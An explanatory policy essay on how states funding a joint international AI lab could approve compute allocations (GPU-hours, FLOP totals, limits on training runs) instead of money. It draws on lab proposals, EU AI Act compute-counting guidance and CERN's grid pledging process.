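# Compute allocations instead of money as the budget that states approve in a joint AI lab

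## What would it mean for states to approve computing time instead of money?

A joint AI lab is a proposed international organisation that several states would found, fund and oversee to build advanced AI models. Supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no direct precedent for states jointly building frontier AI, meaning models as capable as the best of their time.

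The member states of an international organisation normally vote on a budget of money, which a director and staff then spend. A joint AI lab could do the same, or its council, the body in which the member states vote, could instead approve amounts of computing, which people in the field call "compute". For example, the council could approve a number of hours on the lab's chips for each line of work, or limit the compute that goes into any one model. An amount of compute that the states approve for some purpose is a compute allocation.

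### Why compute is the scarce input

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses cost to explain the comparison with CERN. Physicists needed ever larger accelerators, which became too expensive for research groups, then for universities, then for small European countries, until the only way to continue was to pool resources. The AI equivalent of an accelerator is a cluster, a very large number of specialised chips that work together on one job.

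Abecassis and colleagues list compute, talent and data as a lab's three core inputs. They judge that most of the data behind frontier models is already public, and they count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Compute is much less evenly spread. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A group of middle-sized states would therefore find compute the hardest input to assemble, but compute alone would not be enough. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta has struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

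*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives three reasons for buying compute on a large scale. Models improve with size and with more training data, and both require more compute. Researchers go where the chips are, which is part of why so many academics have left for companies. And a lab that wants to try several approaches at once needs more chips than one that tries a single approach. This last reason matters most for a council, because when several programs (lines of work with their own purpose and budget) share one machine, each hour given to one program is unavailable to the others.

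### The units

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips turned out to suit AI too. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is a common reference model, so analysts often convert counts of other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add them up.

A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whatever the chip does in that hour. A team that reserves 1,000 chips for a day has used 24,000 GPU-hours, even if a fault left half of them idle until the evening.

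A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. People usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. This total measures the work that the machine does, unlike GPU-hours, which measure how many GPUs a job occupies and for how long. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, or 10,000 times more.

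A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. Inference is running the trained model to get answers from it. Abecassis and colleagues point out that inference grows with the number of users and can happen in each user's own country, whereas a training run takes the same amount of compute however many people later use the model, and needs it all at once. So training is the natural thing for states to share. A budget for all compute would still have to deal with both, since the same chips can do either. The draft text in *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines compute broadly enough to cover training, validating, deploying and running AI.

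### Four designs for a joint lab

The most detailed costing is European. Juijn and colleagues want a lab whose core mission is trustworthy AI, pursued through several research bets that private companies neglect. They estimate that it would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which holds two AI chips, on at most five campuses, and that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their central figure is €31.5 billion, made up as follows:

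| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Staff (3,000 people at €500,000 a year) | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

Chips, connections, buildings and energy together come to €26 billion, a little over four-fifths of the budget. (The energy figure looks high. The price and load that Juijn and colleagues assume give closer to €0.9 billion, but the difference barely changes the total.) If the lab wrote off the €26 billion over three years and ran every chip around the clock, each chip-hour would cost it roughly €2.50.

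In *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up for the same think tank, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) keep the same total and put about €25 billion of it into data centres. The lab's founding members would be EU and EEA states, with close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They also warn that three years of funding would not be enough, because AI chips last about four years on average and the lab would then have to replace them.

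Abecassis and colleagues have a different membership in mind. Their "bridge powers" are countries with real AI talent and infrastructure but too little of either to keep up with the United States and China alone. The aim is sovereignty: members would not have to choose between depending on foreign models and going without. The *Blueprint* gives no total budget. It projects what the leading projects anywhere will pay for hardware and training:

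| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These are prices for one run and one cluster, not yearly budgets, and a leading lab may undertake several such projects in a year. They come from a simple extrapolation that multiplies the estimated cost of a 2025 run by 2.4 each year and the cost of a 2025 cluster by 1.9. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the figures should be treated with caution, and they quote others who expect much higher ones.

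The American-led designs are larger. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their place in the chip supply chain. The project would hold at least a temporary monopoly on AGI so that it could slow down at dangerous moments, and no single country would control the result. It would pay one or more existing companies to develop AGI and would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would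 otherwise happen. Forethought gives no budget either, but expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, and doubts that governments would easily put that much into one project.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. Belfield considers the programme that built the F-35 fighter the closest model, because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks. The partnership would begin with a pilot cluster and one frontier training run, and would invest in a larger generation only if the pilot went well. Belfield thinks a run of about 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

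According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the private Stargate consortium of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX has committed $500 billion over four years and aims for 10 gigawatts by 2029. The European lab, at 470 megawatts, would have about a twentieth of that power.

Cost forecasts differ widely. Extending the *Blueprint*'s growth rate to 2030 gives a cost of about $38 billion for a leading run, against Forethought's $1 trillion. Part of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about growth, and part may come from accounting, since the cost of a training run can include the whole cluster or only the share of the cluster's life that the run uses. Belfield puts a frontier run in 2024 at $10–100 million if only that share is counted and close to $1 billion if the whole cluster is. The number of FLOP is the same either way. This is a modest reason to show a council compute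 figures, at least alongside the money.

### What the four designs have states approve

All four raise money, and none of them has states approve compute program by program. Several come near it at one point or another.

Juijn and colleagues expect 3 to 10 research programs and leave it to the lab's leadership to divide the compute among them. Petropoulos and colleagues keep that arrangement but say that at least 25% of the lab's resources, counting both compute and spending on staff, should go to "foundational" programs, which cover the basic science of making AI reliable and understandable. They fear that resources would otherwise drift towards quick wins. This compute floor, or guaranteed minimum, is the closest that any of the designs comes to a compute allocation. It differs from a vote in that the founders would set it once, as a principle, for a whole family of programs.

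In the *Blueprint*, compute is one of the things a state could contribute, along with funding, data or talent, in return for a proportionate share of access and licensing rights. Forethought's members would buy equity, which would be sold in stages to finance one training run after another, so in practice investors might be deciding on runs when they decide on money. But the list of major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty does not include the amount of compute, though it does include the choice of company, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). States would need the project's approval for very large runs of their own. Belfield's allies would not vote on a training run, but they would probably learn when it was to happen, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, because a joint project could hardly keep this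 from its partners.

A council that approves compute by program is an extension of these proposals, so the following account of how it would work is inference.

### One money vote and three compute votes

As an invented example, suppose a joint lab owns 50,000 H100 chips. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chips provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, of which about 400 million are usable after repairs, upgrades and gaps between jobs. The lab gives 240 million of these to capabilities work, which makes models able to do more, and 120 million to safety research, which aims to make models reliable and keep them under control. It holds the remaining 40 million in reserve. For comparison, Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and the lab that Juijn and colleagues describe would have 400,000 chips of a newer kind.

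| What the council votes on | What it approves in the invented lab | What management still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A sum for the year, perhaps divided by program | How much compute the money buys, and who uses it |
| Yearly compute total | 400 million GPU-hours | How to divide the hours among programs |
| Hours per program | 240 million for capabilities, 120 million for safety, 40 million in reserve | Which jobs to run, and how large each one is |
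| Limit on single runs | No training run above a stated number of FLOP | How many runs to do below the limit, and for which program |

If the council votes on money and gives safety 30% of the budget, the safety program may spend its share on salaries and leave its researchers waiting for chips. The accounts would still show that the lab had followed the states' decision exactly. Presumably this is why Petropoulos and colleagues apply their 25% to both compute and staff.

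If the lab owns its chips, a vote on the yearly total of computing time decides less than it seems to, because the number of hours the chips can supply is more or less fixed. The states made the main decision earlier, when they agreed to buy the chips. The council could approve fewer hours than the chips can supply, which would leave some idle or free to rent out. If the lab rented its compute from outside, the council would have a real choice about the total every year.

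The vote on hours per program most changes what states control. The 120 million hours for safety can work as a floor and the 240 million for capabilities as a ceiling. Management could then give safety more hours from the reserve or from capabilities, but it would need the council's approval to give capabilities more. A council that wanted to leave management more room could set a lower floor or a higher ceiling.

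Even so, management could spend 240 million hours on 24 training runs of 10 million hours each, or on a single run that occupied all 50,000 chips for 200 days. The program total would be the same, but the single run would produce a much larger model, possibly one with abilities that nobody had seen before. Only a limit on individual runs would bring it to the council's attention. Treaty proposals already include such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training by FLOP thresholds. Such an agreement would cap individual runs but would not govern how a lab divides its computing time.

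A council could combine these votes. It would have to vote money in any case, because somebody must pay for the chips.

### The claims and the objections

Advocates of compute votes could make three claims.

- Compute resists diversion: a program cannot quietly turn chip-hours into something else as it can with euros, and the machine's own records show which jobs used them.
- Compute tracks risk: the lab knows the size of a training run before it begins, while, as Belfield notes, developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.
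- Compute allocations are enforceable: large clusters are few, physical and easy to count, and whoever controls one can refuse a job or, with shared kill switches like those Forethought proposes, shut the whole site down.

The main objections bear on each of these claims and on the cost of the arrangement.

- A label on a program does not settle what its results are good for, and hours that the council approved for safety may yield a more capable model.
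- Better algorithms get more out of the same compute every year, so a fixed number of hours or FLOP permits steadily more powerful models.
- Chips differ in speed and jobs differ in how well they use them, so two programs with equal GPU-hours may do very unequal amounts of work.
- The state on whose territory the computers stand could ignore the vote, and the other members might have no practical way to stop it.
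- Compute budgets leave out salaries and data, and they leave somebody holding the bill when the price of chips or electricity rises.
- States that vote on programs may favour their own industries, a danger Petropoulos and colleagues see in letting members influence program funding, and may slow down a lab that has to move fast.

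## Should the budget count GPU-hours, operations or the largest training run?

Management would have more or less freedom depending on whether the states vote on GPU-hours, total FLOP or the size of a run, and a short formula shows how much.

### From hours to operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies this formula for estimating the compute behind a model:

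FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a job achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour (989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600). A training run of 10^26 FLOP, five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours. The invented lab's 50,000 H100s would finish it in about two months if they did nothing else.

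The council of that lab gave capabilities work 240 million GPU-hours. Its vote allows the lab to use them for either one training run of about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP or three of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP each.

### How far an unchanged vote can stretch

If the lab replaced its chips with newer ones and the council approved 240 million hours again, the states would be approving more computing under the same number. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), rates each of the two chips in a GB200, the superchip that Juijn and colleagues chose for the European lab, at 2.53 H100s. At the same utilisation, 240 million hours on these chips would provide about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times as much as before, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 28 million hours instead of 70 million.

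Lower number precision can also increase the operations a lab gets from its approved GPU-hours. A chip can handle each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. Shorter numbers are quicker to move and multiply, so the H100's peak speed at 8 bits is 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its speed at 16. A lab that switched to 8-bit training and kept the same utilisation would do twice as many FLOP in the same hours, but probably wouldn't get twice the value, because each operation is less exact. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. If a FLOP ceiling did the same, engineers would have a reason to stay with 16 bits. A ceiling in GPU-hours would instead encourage them to switch to 8.

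Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. The Commission assumes 50% in its own H100 example. In a study for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for a model's initial training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating those attempts, which is inference and uses less of a chip's speed. The study's appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%.

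Like slow work, idle time reduces the number of operations per GPU-hour, because a reserved hour counts in full. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to get fewer operations out of each hour than final training runs do, because they involve more debugging, more failed jobs and more waiting between runs.

Together these differences are large. For the same 240 million GPU-hours, the formula gives:

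| Chip | Precision | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 5% | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 15% | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 40% | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| GB200 (one of its two chips) | 16-bit | 40% | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| GB200 (one of its two chips) | 8-bit | 40% | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The last total is 40 times the first. (Epoch AI's ratio of 2.53 compares 8-bit speeds, and the table assumes that it also holds at 16 bits.)

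The balance between programs shifts too. Suppose the safety program spends its 120 million hours mostly on experiments, at 15% utilisation, while capabilities work runs at 40%. Capabilities has twice the hours but does more than five times the FLOP. If the council instead divided FLOP two to one, the program that used its chips less fully would get more hours. At those utilisations, safety would need about 206 million of the 360 million hours, and capabilities would keep 154 million. The programs compete for time on the machine, which hours measure directly.

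A weakness of setting the floor in GPU-hours is that management could reserve the full 120 million for safety and let many of the chips sit idle. The council would notice only if it saw each program's utilisation alongside its hours.

### What H100-equivalents solve

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion operations a second, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. If the council set allocations in H100-equivalent hours, an allocation of 240 million would cover 240 million hours on H100s but only 95 million on the newer GB200 chips. The allocation would therefore cover the same amount of computing on either chip, by this measure, whereas a budget in plain GPU-hours would cover more on the GB200.

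The unit also lets states compare their lab with others. The European lab's 400,000 chips come to about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab. So the European lab would have roughly matched Meta's at that date. But OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

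H100-equivalents adjust only for peak speed. The H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, would count as a full H100 because it has the same peak speed, but its memory and its connections to other chips are slower, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for it. A lab could instead time a standard training job on each kind of chip and use the result to set that chip's conversion rate. But benchmarks also become outdated, and CERN has had to change the one behind its computing unit.

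### Experiments and final runs

A council could vote only on large training runs. It would have few decisions to make, and each would concern a model that might turn out to be dangerous. But most research compute never goes into such runs, so the council's votes would not cover it.

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models:

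| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and models that the companies never released.

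The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the FLOP behind each released model, used the formula in reverse to get GPU-hours, and multiplied by a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. They matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for training before they release the result. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and undisclosed FLOP figures. The error bars are wide, and the estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%.

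The OpenAI figure has a weaker basis. Epoch AI used press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. If it had assumed three years, the total would have been $6 billion, and final runs would have made up about 8% of it.

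These are shares of spending. They are also roughly shares of GPU-hours if an hour costs about the same whatever it is used for. The final runs' share of operations is higher, because experiments perform fewer operations per GPU-hour. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the operations, which is still a small minority.

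If the invented lab divided its compute as OpenAI did, about 23 million of its 240 million GPU-hours for capabilities would go to final training runs. Using all 23 million on one model would allow a run of only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With MiniMax's split, the largest possible run would be 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Under either split, a council whose only power was to approve runs above 10^26 FLOP would never vote, even though the lab would use most of its compute to find better methods.

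The limit would matter more in a large lab than in the small invented one. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints of those ranges give about 210 million GPU-hours. A joint lab might also spend a larger share of its compute on final runs than a leading company does, because it could learn from the leaders which methods work. Denain and Wu found this pattern at one of the two Chinese companies, MiniMax, but not at the other, Z.ai. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

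A lab's largest training run also doesn't have to grow as the lab grows. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Yet OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled that year, according to Epoch AI. About half of its compute in 2025 went to inference, which a limit on training runs would also not cover.

### How official rules count a training run

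A limit on run size also needs a rule about what belongs to the run. The EU has a detailed one, because its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, it asks developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities:

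| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Training a parent model from which the new model learns (distillation) |
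| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, so readers have to infer how to count it. The compute used to update the model clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts it learns from probably does too, because those attempts closely resemble private synthetic data. The compute used to train a separate reward model to score the attempts does not count.

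Excluding exploratory research suits a law meant to find powerful models. A council that used the same rule for its budget would miss most of the spending that Denain and Wu found outside final runs. It would still count some of that spending, because the Commission counts private synthetic data towards the model, whereas Denain and Wu treat it as work done before the final run.

The limit should apply to a model's total compute across all runs, which is how the European Commission counts. The Commission treats whatever a developer does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. If a council instead limited each run to 10^26 FLOP, management could train up to the limit, start a second run from the resulting weights and then a third, and end with a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP without breaking the rule.

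According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that amount and the original counts as a systemic-risk model, the test becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The one-third test would be a poor guide for a joint lab that began with somebody else's published model, because the lab could add a great deal of training to a strong model and remain under the limit. The council would get a more accurate picture if it added the compute used to train the original model to the lab's own.

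According to the AI Act's preamble, developers allocate compute before training begins, so the European Commission expects an estimate before the main run starts. A council could ask management for the same estimate and vote on it. But the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and for the invented lab's 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP for capabilities, that margin is about 10^26 FLOP, the size of a whole large run. GPU-hours are much harder to dispute, because the software that assigns chips to jobs records them.

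A lab can narrow the margin by checking the hardware formula against a second method that the Commission accepts. Training a large language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a piece of text. For each parameter and token, the model uses about two operations as the text passes through it and four as the corrections pass back. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the lab doesn't have to guess its utilisation to get this figure. It can then use the figure and its recorded hours to calculate its actual utilisation. The method is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published, lists complex architectures among the difficulties and discusses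 the need for standard methods.

Companies in the EU report these numbers themselves. In November 2026, several civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute use (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A joint lab's founding agreement could give its members access to the machine's records. Other calls for revision in 2026 have focused on the legal threshold. The Commission planned to review it that year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but as of April had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

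### The three units compared

| Unit of the vote | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per program | Who gets the machine and for how long, from the machine's own records | The size of any one model, the speed of the chips, and whether the chips were busy |
| Total FLOP per program | How much arithmetic a program does, on whatever chips | The size of any one model, the precision of the operations, and time lost on idle chips |
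| FLOP in the largest training run | How much compute goes into the biggest model, before training begins | Experiments, inference, and the number of runs below the limit |

Total FLOP per program is the least useful of these for a council. It is harder to measure than hours and, like hours, does not show how large a model the lab is building. The other two work best together. The council can divide the machine among programs in hours and set a cumulative FLOP limit for each model. The hours should preferably be H100-equivalents, so that new chips do not give a program more compute than the council approved. In the invented lab, the council might approve 240 million H100-equivalent hours for capabilities and require a separate vote on any model above 10^26 FLOP.

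## Where have states already approved computing rather than money?

At CERN, funding agencies from many countries approve processor capacity and storage every year for the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. In EuroHPC, the EU's newer supercomputing partnership, public funders of a shared machine get hours on it in proportion to what they pay, and a board sets conditions for some of those hours. The designers of both schemes wanted to supply computing to scientists and companies and had no reason to limit it, so a joint AI lab could copy only part of what they built.

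### The yearly review at CERN

The collider smashes particles together inside detectors. Four large collaborations of physicists, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, run the main detectors and need computers to process the recorded collisions and simulate many more. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) links these computers. WLCG (2023) counted 165 sites in 42 countries, with over a million processor cores and more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage. CERN's own centre is Tier 0, the large national centres are Tier 1, and the smaller sites are Tier 2.

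The agencies that fund the grid each have a vote on its review board, where the managers of CERN and the grid have none. Under the memorandum quoted in *WLCG Resources* (Bird, 2017), the board approves the computing that each experiment requests for the following year, on the advice of an independent scrutiny group. It takes note of what the agencies and their institutes pledge to supply, but does not approve it. If the pledges fall short, the board asks for more. If that fails, it refers the matter to CERN's committee for the collider experiments, which may tell the experiments to reduce their requests or rank them by priority. The agencies therefore decide together how much computing each experiment should have, but each decides for itself how much to provide.

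The cycle takes more than a year, mainly because sites need about a year to buy equipment. For computing in 2025, it ran roughly as follows (the autumn 2024 step comes from Bird's description of the usual schedule):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | The experiments send in first estimates of what they will need in 2025 |
| October 2023 | The scrutiny group comments on the estimates |
| February 2024 | The experiments report what they used in 2023 and make their formal requests for 2025 |
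| February to April 2024 | The scrutiny group sends written questions, meets each experiment and makes recommendations |
| April 2024 | The review board considers the recommendations |
| Autumn 2024 | The agencies confirm their pledges for 2025 |
| April 2025 | The pledges take effect, for twelve months |

The board once tried to look three to five years ahead. Bird calls this impractical because the experiments could not predict their needs that far in advance and the agencies mostly did not know their budgets. A joint AI lab would face the same difficulty.

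The scrutiny group has eleven members, most from countries that fund the grid, and it asks detailed technical questions. In the October 2023 round, it asked ALICE how much spare capacity it had built into its requests (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2023, *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group*). Six months later, it asked ALICE to show its future needs under two methods of compressing data (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group*). Between the two rounds, ALICE lowered its 2025 figures by 3% for processors and 5% for tape. LHCb lowered its tape figure by 8%, while CMS raised its own by 2%. The group then recommended all four formal requests without changes. It is hard to know how much the group's questions affected the figures, because the collider's schedule also changed between the rounds.

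According to WLCG's *Resource Pledging Process* (2018), each site or group of sites makes its pledge by entering two or three numbers per experiment per year, for processors, disk and in some cases tape. In some countries, the numbers are chosen by managers who may not be technical staff. This suggests that a council of diplomats and officials could approve compute allocations, provided that a body like the scrutiny group checks the requests first.

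The review still works this way. In April 2026 the group reported on computing use in 2025, plans for 2026 and requests for 2027, according to *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026), a report on the meeting by KEK, Japan's particle physics laboratory. The next day the same agencies reviewed ATLAS's accounts for running and upgrading its detector, which are in money, so they already review both computing capacity and money.

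### What the agencies pledged and what the experiments used

The grid rates processors with a benchmark, a standard set of programs that technicians run on each kind of processor to score its speed. The unit of the score is the HS23, and Crépé-Renaudin (2026), in *Tackling the computing challenge*, puts a recent processor core at about 10 HS23. One kHS23-year is 1,000 HS23 of capacity for a year, or about 100 recent cores. In the 2024 report, Allton and colleagues give these figures for 2023, in kHS23-years:

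| Experiment | Recommended | Pledged | Used on the grid and the experiment's own farm | Used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 1,705 | 1,614 | 1,661 | 222 |
| ATLAS | 3,917 | 3,996 | 6,212 | 1,667 |
| CMS | 2,870 | 2,949 | 4,907 | 524 |
| LHCb | 1,363 | 1,297 | 1,402 | 26 |

(The "farm" is the bank of computers that picks out interesting collisions while the detector is running. At other times some experiments use it for ordinary work.)

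ALICE's total use was close to its pledge, but it used 22% more than pledged at CERN and 12% less at the Tier 1 centres, which had less data to process because ALICE had recorded few lead collisions in 2022.

ATLAS used 7,879 kHS23-years in total, equivalent to almost 800,000 recent cores working for a year. This exceeded its pledge, but the scrutiny group has published three different totals for that pledge: 4,266 in the text of the 2024 report, 3,996 in that report's table, and 4,101 in the 2023 report. The group does not explain the differences, though some may arise because it counts use by calendar year while the pledges run from April to March. ATLAS used 85% more than the highest total and 97% more than the lowest. Even without the 1,667 kHS23-years from elsewhere, it exceeded the table's pledge by 55%.

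The additional computing came from many grid sites that had spare processors beyond what they had promised, from supercomputer centres and, in small part for ATLAS, from Amazon's and Google's clouds. The experiments used most of it to simulate collisions. Allton and colleagues do not treat any of this as overspending, and they congratulate ALICE on processing lead collisions at an American supercomputer outside its pledge. ATLAS has come to rely on the surplus. It asked for 4,733 kHS23-years in pledges for 2025 and assumed that it would find another 1,300 elsewhere. The group recommended the request knowing that ATLAS planned to use about 6,000 in total.

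The surplus continued in 2025, when the experiments used about 30% more computing than was pledged, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). In April 2026 Crépé-Renaudin showed a larger gap, with about 1.5 million cores in use against about 920,000 pledged, though these figures probably cover a different period or set of machines. For processors, then, a pledge sets a minimum supply but does not cap use.

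Disk and tape use, by contrast, stayed within the total pledges in 2023, and ATLAS filled 340 of the 342 petabytes of disk pledged to it. There were small exceptions, such as the extra disk that CERN lent LHCb when the experiment's share at Tier 0 filled up. The difference probably comes from what happens to unused capacity. An hour of processor time that nobody uses is gone, so a site loses little by giving it away, whereas lent disk stays full until somebody deletes the data. GPU-hours are lost in the same way as processor time. When chips stand idle, a joint lab's managers will want to give them to whichever program has a job ready, whatever the council voted.

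The table also shows a weakness in voluntary pledges. The pledges totaled 9,856 kHS23-years, almost exactly the 9,855 that the scrutiny group had recommended. But ATLAS and CMS were each pledged 79 more than recommended, while ALICE was 91 short and LHCb 66 short. Agencies pledge to particular experiments, presumably the ones their own physicists work on, and a surplus for one does not pass automatically to another. Allton and colleagues warned in 2023 that LHCb's shortfall kept recurring and might eventually compromise its work. If the members of a joint AI lab could each choose which programs to supply, a program with few national backers, as safety research could easily be, might end up short even though the lab as a whole had enough. It would be safer for the members to contribute computing to one pool and divide the hours by vote.

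### How the grid changed its unit

Until 2023 the grid measured processors with a benchmark called HEP-SPEC06, which consists of general-purpose test programs from 2006. Its replacement, HEPScore23, runs software from physics experiments, so its scores should better reflect how fast a processor does the grid's work. Crépé-Renaudin adds that the new benchmark is meant to cope better with a mix of hardware.

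The change of benchmark could have forced the renegotiation of every pledge on record. The scrutiny group avoided this by leaving all the old figures as they were and assuming that one unit of HEP-SPEC06 was roughly equal to one of HEPScore23. It said that it would keep checking whether this was right. The two benchmarks may still rate a particular processor differently, in which case a site's contribution goes up or down on paper although its machines are the same.

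A joint AI lab could introduce a new unit in the same way, fixing the conversion so that existing allocations keep their value on the lab's current chips. It would probably have to do so more often than the grid, which kept its old unit for well over a decade, because AI chips and the number formats they handle best change every couple of years.

GPUs also make the grid's unit harder to apply. ALICE already uses them to process collisions, and Allton and colleagues convert that work into an equivalent amount of ordinary processor time. They also report that supercomputers now provide much of their computing power through GPUs and similar chips, which the experiments can use well only after major changes to their software. Someone at the April 2026 meeting asked whether the scrutiny group was considering how GPUs would affect its figures, and KEK recorded the answer only as yes.

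The group looks separately at efficiency, the share of reserved time in which the processor is working, because benchmarks don't show whether a job uses its processor well. In 2023 ALICE's efficiency was 72% at CERN and 62% at the Tier 2 sites, while ATLAS stayed above 85% on the grid. Allton and colleagues recommended that ALICE put staff on the problem and report back. The council of a joint lab could make the same recommendation to a program with low utilisation.

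### How far the grid is a model for an AI lab

The grid shows that states can vote program by program in physical units for many years without great trouble. A vote that limits a program would need several things the grid lacks.

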